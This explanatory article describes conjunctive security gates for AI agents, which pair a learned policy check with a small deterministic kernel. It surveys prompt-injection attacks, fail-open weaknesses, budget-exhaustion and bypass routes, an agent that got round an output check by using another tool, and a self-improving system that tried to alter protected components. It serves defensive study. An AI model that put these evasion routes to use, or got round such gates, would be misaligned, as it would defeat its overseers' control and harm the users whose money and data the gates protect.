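# Two-Check Gates for AI Agents: Policy Checks, Kernel Enforcement and the Rule That Both Must Allow

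## What are the two checks, and why keep them apart?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Given a request, it works out steps and proposes actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or running a command on a computer. A two-check gate lets a proposed action run only if two separate components both allow it. The *policy check*, which may be a learned model or a set of rules, judges whether the action is acceptable. The *kernel* is a small, trusted, deterministic program (the same inputs always produce the same answer) that controls the only route by which an action can reach the outside world. A gate that requires every check to allow an action is called a *conjunctive gate*, after the logical AND.

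Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, already used in everyday engineering, have access to private repositories and terminals. They judge that most agent frameworks don't guard the points where outside text comes in and actions go out.

### From proposal to outside effect

Zou and colleagues, who propose an operating system for agents, describe an agent's work as a loop of perception, cognition and execution. During perception, the agent takes in user messages, web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents. During cognition, the model reasons over this material, consults any stored memory and breaks the goal into steps. During execution, the agent calls tools, writes files or hands sub-tasks to other agents.

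The model produces only text, such as a line with the name of a payment tool, a recipient and an amount. That line is a *proposal*. Money moves when an ordinary program reads the line and calls the bank's interface. To *emit* a proposal is to release it for that step. In a position paper, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe a gate they designed. The model picks an action from a fixed list of types and fills in the details. A checker that contains no language model compares the proposal with its context, such as the user's identity and the scope of the session. If the checker allows the proposal, a trusted adapter translates it into a real tool call, so the model never issues a raw call to a privileged tool.

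The check has to come before the call because many effects can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds a mathematical theory of such gates on this point. In Ray's model, a blocked proposal counts as a "no-op", an action with no outside effect, so a refusal can never turn a history that obeys the rules into one that breaks them. Ray notes that this simplification ignores the time a refusal takes and the fact that the agent may see it and retry or change what it proposes next.

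### Prompt injection

Even when the user is honest, the model may read text that someone else wrote. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an application is likely to fetch data. When a user later asks an ordinary question, the application retrieves the planted text and adds it to the model's input, and the model follows the instructions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Invisible text on a web page was enough to steer a chat assistant reading the page from the browser's sidebar.

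Email makes delivery even easier, since the attacker only has to send a message. An assistant that can read mail, access personal data and send mail could leak that data with no human involved. Greshake and colleagues add that an injected message could spread like a computer worm, with each infected assistant mailing it to others.

Bhattarai and Vu trace the weakness to the model's input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents all arrive as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The markers that label text as instructions are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data through separate channels.

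From this, Bhattarai and Vu derive the theorem that if a system uses content alone to decide what counts as a command, some attacker-written content will pass as a command with non-zero probability. The proof is a sketch, and it depends heavily on the premise that well-chosen content can cross any boundary learned from content. The theorem rules out only a guarantee against such attacks, and allows that training can lower their success rate. It applies equally to a learned filter that reads the same mixed stream, and many policy checks are such filters.

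Ray ran a small agent of seven billion parameters through 949 episodes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to attacks as they work. With no gate in place, the attacks succeeded in 45 episodes, or 4.7%. An attacker who adapted to this particular agent might succeed far more often, so the figure doesn't estimate the danger in real use.

### An assistant with three rules

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money on a user's behalf. In a slightly adapted form, it has three rules:

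1. The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Transfers to any one recipient never total more than $1,000 in a day.
3. After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing.

The $1,000 is illustrative; Ray's own version has an unspecified cap, *c*.

A short program can compute rule 2. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and before each transfer it tests whether

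total so far + new amount ≤ 1,000.

Suppose a plumber has received payments of $600 and $300 today. A proposal to send another $200 would bring the total to $1,100, so the program denies it and leaves the total at $900. A proposal for $100 passes because it brings the total to exactly the $1,000 limit. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot set, because a false date would reset the daily total. Rule 3 is even simpler because it needs only one stored bit, which flips when the user revokes access.

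Rule 1 is harder to check than whether an address is on a list, because whether a message contains personal data depends on what the message means. A search for digit patterns will find a card number but not "she starts chemotherapy on Monday and will be away until May", which is personal if the thread makes clear who "she" is. Ray treats this as a question that only a fallible judge can answer. His judge scores each proposal and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. The check can allow a harmful proposal, which is a *miss*, or deny an acceptable one, which is a *false block*. Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer and false blocks more common.

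### Why one component is not enough

If a designer assigns all three rules to a single language model, the model has to keep track of the running totals and the revocation while it reads text that an attacker may have written. An email announcing that the finance office has raised the cap to $5,000 might then change the verdict on rule 2, which persuasion should not affect. Also, nobody can establish by inspection that a model with billions of parameters will deny every transfer over the limit.

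A small program, by contrast, handles the cap perfectly but cannot interpret the sentence about chemotherapy. Programmers could keep adding tests for personal data, but each addition makes the whole program longer and harder to verify, including the part that protects the money.

The policy check handles rule 1, which depends on meaning, and it may be large, fallible and often updated. The kernel enforces rules 2 and 3, and every action must pass through it to run, so it stays small enough for people to verify. Suppose an injected email tells the assistant to transfer $5,000 to a stranger and forward last month's payslips to an outside address. The kernel denies the transfer whatever the email's wording. Protecting the payslips depends on the policy check. If the email fools it, the kernel as described has no rule that would stop the assistant from forwarding them.

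Bhattarai and Vu would not call a learned policy check a security boundary. They reserve that term for deterministic enforcement outside the model, and they hold that a filter that only lowers the attack rate is not good enough for high-stakes work. That is a fair point about guarantees, but the operator has few alternatives for a rule like rule 1. The operator can replace it with a cruder rule that a program can compute, such as no email to anyone off the list, which also blocks harmless messages, or keep the rule as written and rely on a check that sometimes errs.

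Their own guarantee is also limited, as they acknowledge. It covers only authorisation, meaning that forbidden actions do not run, so permitted actions can still cause harm. For example, a $900 transfer to an attacker's account breaks none of the three rules.

### Where the division comes from

The kernel grew out of a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treated the main threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An agent manipulated by an injected email is in much the same position.

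The study's answer was the *reference monitor*, the idea that every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device goes through a check against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can alter the check itself.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
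- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson measured GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this standard. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Penetration exercises had already succeeded against it, and Anderson explained that further exercises could not show it was secure, because when testers fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The requirements also depend on conditions they do not cover, namely that the system identifies its users correctly, the hardware works and someone guards the building.

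Anderson called the software part of this mechanism the "security kernel", and the kernel of a two-check gate is a kernel in his sense. The word more commonly refers to the core of an operating system, which manages memory, files, processes and devices. An operating-system kernel can support a gate but cannot replace one. As Zou and colleagues observe, a prompt injection inside a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A call that writes a file looks the same at that level whether the file's contents are legitimate or come from a poisoned memory entry. The component that applies rule 2 needs to be able to identify a recipient and an amount.

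*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. One of them, economy of mechanism, is another reason to keep the kernel small. Ordinary users do not attempt improper access, so a flaw that permits it can go unnoticed through years of normal use, and only techniques such as line-by-line inspection will find it.

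Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless some condition grants it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. They reasoned that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which users soon complain about, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed. The same reasoning favours a gate that *fails closed*, meaning it denies when a check crashes, times out or cannot decide.

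Requiring both checks to allow an action is an example of what "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is more robust than a lock that needs one because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations after locking it. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. This protection depends on keeping the two checks separate. If the policy check can rewrite the kernel's code, a single breach of the policy check can compromise both.

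Network engineers later gave the two roles their standard names. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) deals with which traffic may reserve capacity on a network. In this framework, a *policy enforcement point* in the router passes a request to a *policy decision point*, often on another machine, and carries out the decision it gets back. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for access rules in general, keeps both terms. A kernel does more than this kind of enforcement point, which has to carry out the decision it receives. In the payments example, the kernel need not release a transfer that breaks the cap, even if the policy check allows it.

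"Policy" in these standards means a written set of rules. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, it means the learned function that chooses an action for each situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way when it describes a *shield*, a component that keeps a learner within a safety rule. The policy check of a two-check gate is the component that returns a verdict on a proposal, which is different from both the written rules and the learned function.

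Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. The other, which is closer to a gate, checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The shield has to account for later consequences. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield rules out every state from which the car can no longer avoid the fall. The guarantee holds however the learner works inside, but only if the simplified model covers everything the real surroundings can do. Later work such as *Follow the STARs* (2025) also treats the learned policy as a black box, so engineers don't have to rebuild it whenever the rule changes.

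Ray places his gate in this lineage and explains how it differs. A shield assumes that a program can determine whether a state is safe, and that a finite model describes the environment. Neither assumption holds for the email assistant. Recipients and amounts have no fixed range, and a component that can be wrong has to judge whether a message gives away personal data.

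## How does an action pass through the gate, and where does the kernel sit?

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to pay an electrician's $400 invoice. The assistant has already sent this electrician $500 today, and the cap per recipient is still $1,000. The path described here combines features of several published designs.

### One transfer, step by step

The model reads the invoice and writes a structured proposal with an action type, a recipient, an amount and a currency. Bhattarai and Vu call a language for such proposals a *finite action calculus* and define it as a tuple (A, T, P, σ). Here, A is a finite set of action types, T specifies which kinds of value each parameter may take, and P is the set of policy rules. The function σ takes an action type, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny.

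If a type is not in A, no proposal can trigger it. The operator of the email assistant would include "transfer" and "send email" and might leave out "run a command". Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that a fixed list makes agents less useful by saying that the operator can add any legitimate action, as long as it isn't free-form execution. That exception matters because a type called "run a command" with an unrestricted text field would technically fit the list while letting the model do almost anything.

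Next, a trusted parser converts the proposal to a *canonical form*, a single way of writing each action. To a person, "$400", "400.00 USD" and "400,00" may mean the same amount, but a program that treats the comma as a thousands separator reads "400,00" as forty thousand. The canonical form of this transfer might be the account number without spaces, the amount in whole cents and a currency code. If the parser left account numbers as the model wrote them, the running total could count one account, written with and without spaces, as two recipients, each with its own $1,000 limit. The parser therefore has to give the same form to proposals with the same effect, and it should reject a proposal it can read in two ways.

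Computer commands are much harder to put in canonical form than payments. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a security design for agents that checks a command against pattern rules only after filling in the command's variables and abbreviations, since a variable can hide the dangerous part. The filled-in command can still leave out what matters. When a command runs a script, Parallax checks the command but not the script itself, a limitation that Fokou acknowledges.

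The policy check now receives the canonical transfer and any context it needs, such as the invoice and the user's request. It checks whether the payment matches what the user wanted and returns allow, deny or an *escalation*, which sends the proposal to a human. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies two more verdicts for such gates, "modify", which allows an altered version of the action, and "defer", which suspends it until more information arrives.

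An allow must apply to one action only. The gate can ensure this by attaching a hash of the action's canonical form to the allow. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the form changes, so an allow for $400 doesn't work for $4,000. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) also gives each authorisation an expiry time and a single-use number, which stops an agent from using one approval to pay twice.

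The kernel then examines the same canonical transfer. It confirms that the policy check allowed this exact action, that the user hasn't revoked access, and that the new total of $500 + $400 = $900 is within the cap. It has to check the cap and add the $400 to the running total in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two $400 proposals that arrive together could both pass against the old total of $500 and take the day's payments to $1,300.

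If the kernel allows the transfer, a trusted adapter builds the bank request from the canonical form, rather than from the model's original text, and adds the key the bank requires. No other component should hold this key. If the agent's process also had a copy, any code running there could contact the bank directly without passing either check. In AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues keep the agent's private key inside the trusted component, so agent code can request a signature but never reads the key. Dobrin and Chmiel criticise proposals to authorise agents' actions through OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, because the agent would then hold the credential that authorises its own actions.

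Finally, the gate writes a log entry with the canonical action, both verdicts and the outcome. In Parallax, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole machine could still rebuild the chain from the changed entry onward. Dobrin and Chmiel guard against this by having the operator sign the chain with a key the kernel doesn't hold. Zou and colleagues also compare the log with the agent's account of its work, which exposes actions the agent claims to have taken but never took.

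### Why the kernel judges last

The order of the checks can affect what a conjunctive gate emits, because checks take time and circumstances can change while they run. Order wouldn't matter if the action and both verdicts were fixed. Fokou measured median delays of 1.9 seconds at Parallax's learned-classifier stage and 2.1 seconds at its language-model stage. During those seconds, the user may revoke access or another payment to the electrician may go through. If the kernel had already given its verdict, it would have used an out-of-date total.

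The verdict "modify" creates a similar problem. Suppose the kernel approves the $400 transfer, and the policy check then changes the amount to $600 to match the invoice. The payment would bring the day's total to $1,100, although the kernel approved only $400. The kernel therefore has to check the proposal after every component that can alter it has finished.

Speed is one reason to run the simple checks first. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate that runs four fast checks before its language model, so a malformed request never reaches the model. The five checks that use no language model, plus the log entry, took 11.3 microseconds per call. The language model took 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. A kernel can test a proposal early and again at the end to get the advantages of both, since the repeat takes almost no time. A short gap remains between the kernel's final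 verdict and the bank's action, and changes during that gap need a separate remedy.

### Who decides and who enforces

Bhattarai and Vu's Command Gate has no learned check and leaves the whole decision to σ. They state a theorem that no output from the model can cause an action outside A, or one that σ denies, if the implementation of σ is deterministic, contains no language model and achieves *complete mediation*. Complete mediation means that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate.

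Because the theorem assumes that condition, it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice as a list of what engineers have to establish, and complete mediation is the hardest item. Bhattarai and Vu also set evaluation targets, including no forbidden tool calls on injection benchmarks, false blocks below 5% and a median delay under 50 milliseconds, but they report no results against them.

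Parallax does include learned checks. It runs the agent in one process and everything that can act in another, which Fokou calls the engine. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes normally can't read or change. The engine passes each proposal through up to four tiers:

- Tier 0 applies written rules based on the action type and the file path. They can deny a proposal, allow it at once or send it to a higher tier.
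- Tier 1 runs 37 pattern rules alongside a learned classifier, and either can block.
- Tier 2 gives the action to a separate language model that knows nothing of the conversation.
- Tier 3 asks a human and denies the action if nobody answers within 300 seconds.

Within Tier 1, both the classifier and the pattern rules must allow an action, but Parallax as a whole is not a conjunctive gate because actions that Tier 0 allows never reach these checks. By default, seven action types, including sending email, deleting files and making web requests, also skip the classifier because it had flagged too many harmless examples. The pattern rules still apply to these actions, and the language model in Tier 2 evaluates them instead of the classifier.

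Parallax blocks an action if a tier crashes or times out. But if the classifier isn't installed, the system logs one warning and continues with the pattern rules alone. The language model is limited by default to 100 calls a day, after which the system falls back on Tiers 0 and 1. Fokou considers those two tiers safe on their own, but in his breakdown of 280 blocked attacks, the language model or a human stopped 74. This suggests that an attacker could benefit from using up the daily calls.

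Fokou left out the agent's model and sent tool calls straight to the engine, so that the test did not rely on a well-behaved agent. The test set had 280 harmful calls and 50 legitimate ones. The default configuration blocked 277 of the harmful calls and none of the legitimate ones. The three it missed were ambiguous calls that the language model judged harmless. Fokou withholds the conversation from this model to make it harder to manipulate, but this also gives it less information to judge by. With the classifier active for every action type, Parallax blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

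Fokou obtained these figures after earlier tests had exposed gaps and he had added deny rules and 17 patterns. They measure how a tuned gate handles a set of cases written for testing. An attacker who studied the gate and adapted to it could get past it more often.

Zou and colleagues combine permissions before they consider individual actions. In AgentKernel, the developer declares the most that an agent may ever do, the operator grants some of it, and the kernel narrows this further according to context. The agent ends up with the intersection of the three sets:

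S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

If the operator grants only "send email", the agent can't pay the electrician, even though the developer declared transfers as a possible use. The operator also can't give the agent more than the developer declared, even by mistake. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions must likewise be a subset of its parent's.

AgentKernel first applies deterministic rules to each tool call. A language model examines only the cases that these rules pass on to it, so an action that the rules settle gets no learned check. Zou and colleagues haven't verified the system's security properties by machine, and they say they don't claim that the trusted part is small. The trusted part includes a remote registry that issues identities, the local kernel, the adapters and part of the operating-system kernel. This is a weakness under Anderson's requirement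 that the mechanism be small.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, launched in April 2026, evaluates deterministic rules but doesn't control the route to execution. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, it attaches to hooks in agent frameworks and runs inside the agent's process. Zou and colleagues quote its description as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Enforcement therefore depends on the framework calling the toolkit and applying its decision.

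Another Microsoft design, the Authorization Fabric, is a pattern from a community blog post rather than a product. It moves the decision to a separate service outside the agent, which network admission control calls the policy decision point, but the agent's runtime still has to request the decision and carry it out. Under the pattern's guidance, builders must route every tool call through the authorisation check, so the design's security depends on how well they do so.

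### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, a company that offers its own kernel, so their comparison with Microsoft's designs isn't neutral. But they set out more fully than most what a kernel has to achieve. They assume that the agent may be hostile, and they derive four properties from that assumption:

1. *Process separation.* The control runs in its own process, and the agent can't write to its code, configuration or stored data.
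2. *Enforcement before the action, on the only path.* Every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, because the deployment provides no other route.
3. *Failing closed at two levels.* The system denies a request if the kernel is unreachable, returns an error or sends an answer with an invalid signature. The agent also refuses to start without a working kernel, and it stops consequential actions if it loses contact later.
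4. *Signed evidence outside the system.* Every allowed action produces a log entry that outsiders can verify, and the signing key for the chain stays out of the kernel's reach.

Dobrin and Chmiel consider each property necessary and none sufficient. The signed log, for instance, can't prevent harm. A compromised kernel could still release a transfer, but anyone with the operator's public key could work out what the verdict should have been and notice the mismatch.

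Requests pass through four checkpoints, which Dobrin and Chmiel call seams, on their way to the kernel. The seams are in the web server, in the application's request handling, at the point where the program calls a tool and in the client library that contacts the kernel. Each can deny a request, and the build fails if any is missing. The seams protect against a route that a developer forgot to check, but the four checks aren't independent. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that if the kernel returned "allow" for every request, all four would let the action through.

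The kernel's routes are fixed when engineers compile it, so an agent can't add one at runtime. Rules that have to change during operation live in a separate Python program. If that program's set of patterns is empty, it means "allow everything for this path", the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Dobrin and Chmiel treat setting the patterns as a privileged operation, which makes an accident less likely, but an empty set still allows everything for that path.

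They support the third property with two machine-checked proofs. The first uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Z3 examined a simplified model of the gate and proved that, for every state σ of that model (here σ is a state, not Bhattarai and Vu's function):

(gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ)) ⇒ (allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ))

If a fail-closed gate lets a request through, then the verdict was allow and no communication error occurred. Z3 also confirmed that the model includes a fail-open configuration, so the fail-closed condition is not automatically met. The theorem does not apply when an operator chooses the fail-open setting.

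The other proof concerns the production code. Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs on all possible inputs within set bounds, verified one function in the client's circuit breaker. As in an electrical circuit, the breaker is "closed" during normal operation. After repeated failures, it becomes "open" and stops calls to the service. After a cooldown period, it becomes "half-open" and lets a single trial call through.

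The function has three inputs: the breaker's state, whether the cooldown has ended, and whether a trial call is in progress. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kani confirmed that the function permits a call only if the breaker is closed, if it is half-open with no trial in progress, or if it is open and the cooldown has ended.

This function decides whether the client may try to contact the kernel, not whether the $400 transfer is within the cap. Dobrin and Chmiel also run all 12 combinations as an ordinary test, so the proof covers no additional inputs. The proof is useful because it applies to the shipped function, whereas Z3 checked a model that might differ from the code.

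Neither proof covers the code that reads the clock and works out the breaker's state, which lies outside the verified function. Dobrin and Chmiel state that they have tested but not proved the signing and verification of authorisations, the log's integrity structure and the evaluation of policy. Neither proof shows that the gate sits on the only path to the bank, and whether it does depends on each deployment. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore go too far in saying that the two proofs together establish the paper's "central safety claim".

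The developers' experience shows why the unproved parts matter. They wrote the kernel in Python, then rewrote it in Rust. Before the switch, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and found identical outputs, except in four fields, such as timestamps, that they expected to differ. After deployment, they began a daily comparison on the live system. Its first run found nine differences that a sampled test had missed, some of which affected decisions.

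Dobrin and Chmiel also tested the kernel against a program that tried to escape the kernel's control. They used a replica of their company's self-improving AI system, which proposes changes to its own components. In 1,000 attempts, the kernel refused all 704 changes to protected components and allowed 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused another 300 changes, including harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 adversarial authorisation requests, they recorded no bypass.

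These results are encouraging, but the company chose the attacks and ran the tests itself. It assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key, and it didn't confirm that allowed changes took lasting effect. Dobrin and Chmiel had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

### Three places for the kernel

Designers can place a check inside the agent's process, in a separate process or gateway, or in the operating-system kernel. Each position gives the check different information and exposes it to different people and programs.

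| Position | Information available | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Tool calls, the user's request and the agent's working state | Any code that runs in the same process |
| Separate process or gateway | Tool names, parameters and responses, plus any context that another component supplies | Whoever controls the gateway's machine or its rules |
| Operating-system kernel | Access to files, networks and processes, but not the purpose of an action | Anyone with operating-system-kernel privileges |

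A policy check benefits from access to the agent's working state. Galileo Agent Control, a commercial framework that Dobrin and Chmiel review, runs in the agent's process because its designers wanted to inspect every step of the agent's work. But an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in such a check because, as Son explains, code in the same process can skip it, replace it or change its result. Galileo's own launch material described a production agent that avoided an output check by taking the action through a different tool. A check inside the agent's process can catch an honest agent's mistakes, but it can't serve as the kernel.

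With a gateway, the agent connects to an intermediary instead of directly to the tools. Errico points out that this requires little change to the agent and that agent code can't avoid the gateway if the network sends all tool traffic through it. If the gateway is down, tool calls fail. But the gateway misses anything that doesn't use the tool protocol, such as direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands.

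The gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request unless another component passes it on. The kernel hardly needs the request, because it can add up payments to the electrician without the reason for them, but the policy check needs it to judge whether the payment is legitimate. The request should come directly from the user interface, since a manipulated agent could supply a false version.

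Errico's specification also covers agents that run on another company's service, where the customer doesn't control the network, the code or the machine. In that case, the vendor has to build the control points, and the customer depends on the vendor to operate them.

The operating-system kernel is the hardest of the three positions for an agent to interfere with. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to attach small programs that observe or restrict system calls. Errico concludes that such monitoring can't decide context-dependent cases on its own, because system calls don't show what an action means. He recommends it as a backstop for a gate that evaluates the action's meaning.

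AgentKernel combines the two levels. Once its rules have allowed a tool call, it works out which files and network addresses the tool needs and has the operating-system kernel restrict the tool, and every process it starts, to those. A gateway can't stop a malicious tool from accepting a harmless-looking request and then doing something else, but these restrictions limit what the tool can reach. They wouldn't stop a tool from sending the wrong amount to the right bank, because that uses only permitted connections. AgentKernel also depends on eBPF, so operating systems without it would need an equivalent.

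Son goes further and places a learned check inside the operating-system kernel. His gate controls tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. He built the gate into Anima OS, his experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can reach the system only through functions that the kernel provides.

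Each tool call passes through six layers. The first four check that the call is well formed, that the agent's trust level permits the tool, that the agent isn't making calls too quickly, and that the arguments contain no known injection phrases. Next, the gate gives a language model a description of the call and compares the scores the model assigns to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word. This needs only one pass through the model and no written answer. The last layer applies 12 fixed rules. If the language model is unavailable, the gate denies every tool call, which is safe but stops the agent completely.

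Son tested the gate with and without the language model on 101 prompts, 37 of them dangerous. He used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dangerous calls the gate caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Without the model, F1 fell from 0.789 to 0.357. On these prompts, the fixed rules were a poor substitute for a model that interprets meaning, although the complete gate still made errors.

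Placing the model in the operating-system kernel makes it hard to tamper with, but an attacker can still try to mislead it through the text of the tool call. It can be a *fooled check*, one that runs its intended code but returns a wrong verdict because of its input. The arrangement also adds a large model to the most privileged part of the system. The bare-metal kernel of Anima OS has about 194,000 lines of Rust, not counting the model. One line of Rust often compiles to several machine instructions, so the kernel is probably larger than GCOS III, which Anderson judged too big to analyse completely. Son's language model functions as a policy check, and running at the highest privilege doesn't make it a kernel in Anderson's sense.

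### Testing complete mediation

Every design discussed so far depends on the gate being the only way an agent can affect the outside world. Zou and colleagues assume that an agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters, and they make whoever deploys the system responsible for ensuring this. A password left in a configuration file could let an agent bypass the gate without raising an alarm, because the gate records only the actions that reach it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company's agents reached outside systems from a supposedly isolated environment that year.

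Son tested the assumption by listing 59 routes in Anima OS and checking each one. The gate covered all 20 registered tools and 15 of the 18 functions that the sandbox offers to agents. The other three functions only read information. The remaining 21 routes were system calls available to ordinary programs. Eight of these reached the gate and seven touched nothing it protects, but six reached protected resources without any check.

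Son claimed in an earlier version of his paper that the gate covered all 123 paths. The revised result is much more useful because it identifies six gaps that he can close. Sandboxed agents can't make system calls directly, which limits the immediate danger. Even so, his list of paths can include only the ones he thought of.

Each time Parallax starts, it tests its isolation by having the agent's process try to write a file on the host machine, read a known file, connect to an unauthorised address and reach the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. These probes can catch a badly configured sandbox at startup, but they cover only a few routes, and a route that opens later goes unnoticed until the next start.

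Dobrin and Chmiel run a background program that looks for allowed actions that didn't pass through the expected seams. It can find only actions that left a trace in the records it reads. For payments, the operator can use the bank's statement, which is a better source because the agent doesn't write it. If a transfer appears on the statement but not in the gate's log, it bypassed the gate.

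## What can be proved when both checks must say yes?

A gate judges each proposal in some state. Let s be that state, which for the email assistant includes the day's totals and whether the user has revoked access, and let a be the proposal in canonical form. If P(s, a) is the policy check's verdict and K(s, a) is the kernel's, a conjunctive gate returns

G(s, a) = P(s, a) ∧ K(s, a)

where ∧ is the logical AND. Of the four possible combinations, one leads to an emitted action:

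| Policy check | Kernel | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | emit |
| allow | deny | deny |
| deny | allow | deny |
| deny | deny | deny |

The same definition works with sets. In any state, the policy check allows some set of proposals, A_P(s), and the kernel allows another, A_K(s). The gate permits the overlap:

A_G(s) = A_P(s) ∩ A_K(s)

Suppose the electrician has received $500 today, and the agent could propose $400 for a genuine invoice, $450 for no stated reason, or $800 for another genuine invoice. The kernel would allow the $400 and $450 transfers, since neither takes the day's total past $1,000. A policy check that looks for an invoice would allow the $400 and $800 transfers, so only the $400 transfer passes both checks.

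If either check denies a proposal, the gate denies it whatever the other check returns, a property called *absorbing deny*. The order of the checks does not affect the verdict, as long as the proposal and the state stay fixed while they run. In a given state, adding a third check, Q, cannot enlarge the permitted set, because A_P(s) ∩ A_K(s) ∩ A_Q(s) is a subset of A_P(s) ∩ A_K(s).

Each of these laws can be proved in one line, and several designers have also checked them by computer. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studied gates that return one of five verdicts and combined the verdicts by taking the strictest. A program tested every combination of one to four verdicts and confirmed in 17,151 checks that order and repetition never changed the combined verdict and that adding a gate never made it less strict. These findings apply only when no gate rewrites the proposal.

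The overlap rule extends from single actions to whole sets of permissions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines how to combine policies, such as those of a company and one of its teams. The combined policy allows only the tools that both policies allow and takes the smaller budget. It requires human approval if either policy does, and it keeps every record that either requires. If the company allows email and transfers up to $1,000, and the team allows email, transfers and calendar access with a $600 budget, the agent gets email and transfers with a $600 budget. The paper proves that this combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies both policies. Being the least restrictive matters because a gate that denied everything would also satisfy both.

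An older form of the idea is the "deny-overrides" rule in XACML, the OASIS standard for access rules, under which one deny outweighs any number of permits. Besanson therefore doesn't claim the strictest-verdict rule as new. Deny-overrides and a conjunctive gate can differ when no rule applies to an action. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a security monitor for agents that run shell commands, has a policy language in which any matching deny rule wins, but if no rule matches, the policy uses a default that its author may set to allow. A conjunctive gate needs a positive allow from each check. A check that allows by default still meets that requirement, so when no rule applies, the gate is no stricter than its checks' defaults.

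### Escalation, errors and human approval

Checks in working systems also escalate, crash and time out. To include escalation, a designer can rank the verdicts from allow through escalate to deny and have the gate return the strictest one it receives. If the gate also fails closed, the results are as follows:

| Policy check | Kernel allows | Kernel denies | Kernel crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
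| allow | emit | deny | deny |
| escalate | ask a human | deny | deny |
| deny | deny | deny | deny |
| crashes or times out | deny | deny | deny |

An escalated proposal does not run until someone answers. Of Besanson's five verdicts, escalate and block likewise hold the action back, while admit, substitute and degrade let some version of it run.

A gate *fails open* if it allows an action when a check crashes, times out or can't decide. In the milder version, the gate replaces the missing verdict with an allow. The kernel's deny still blocks the action, but while the policy check is down, only the kernel's check applies and nothing protects the payslips. Anyone who can crash the policy check, perhaps with a very long email, can therefore disable it. In the worse version, an error in one check makes the whole gate return allow. If the policy check crashes, the gate then allows a $5,000 transfer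 even though the kernel correctly denies it, so deny no longer absorbs. Adding a check to such a gate can make it allow more actions, since a crash in the new check also opens the gate. Dobrin and Chmiel's Z3 proof assumes that neither version occurs.

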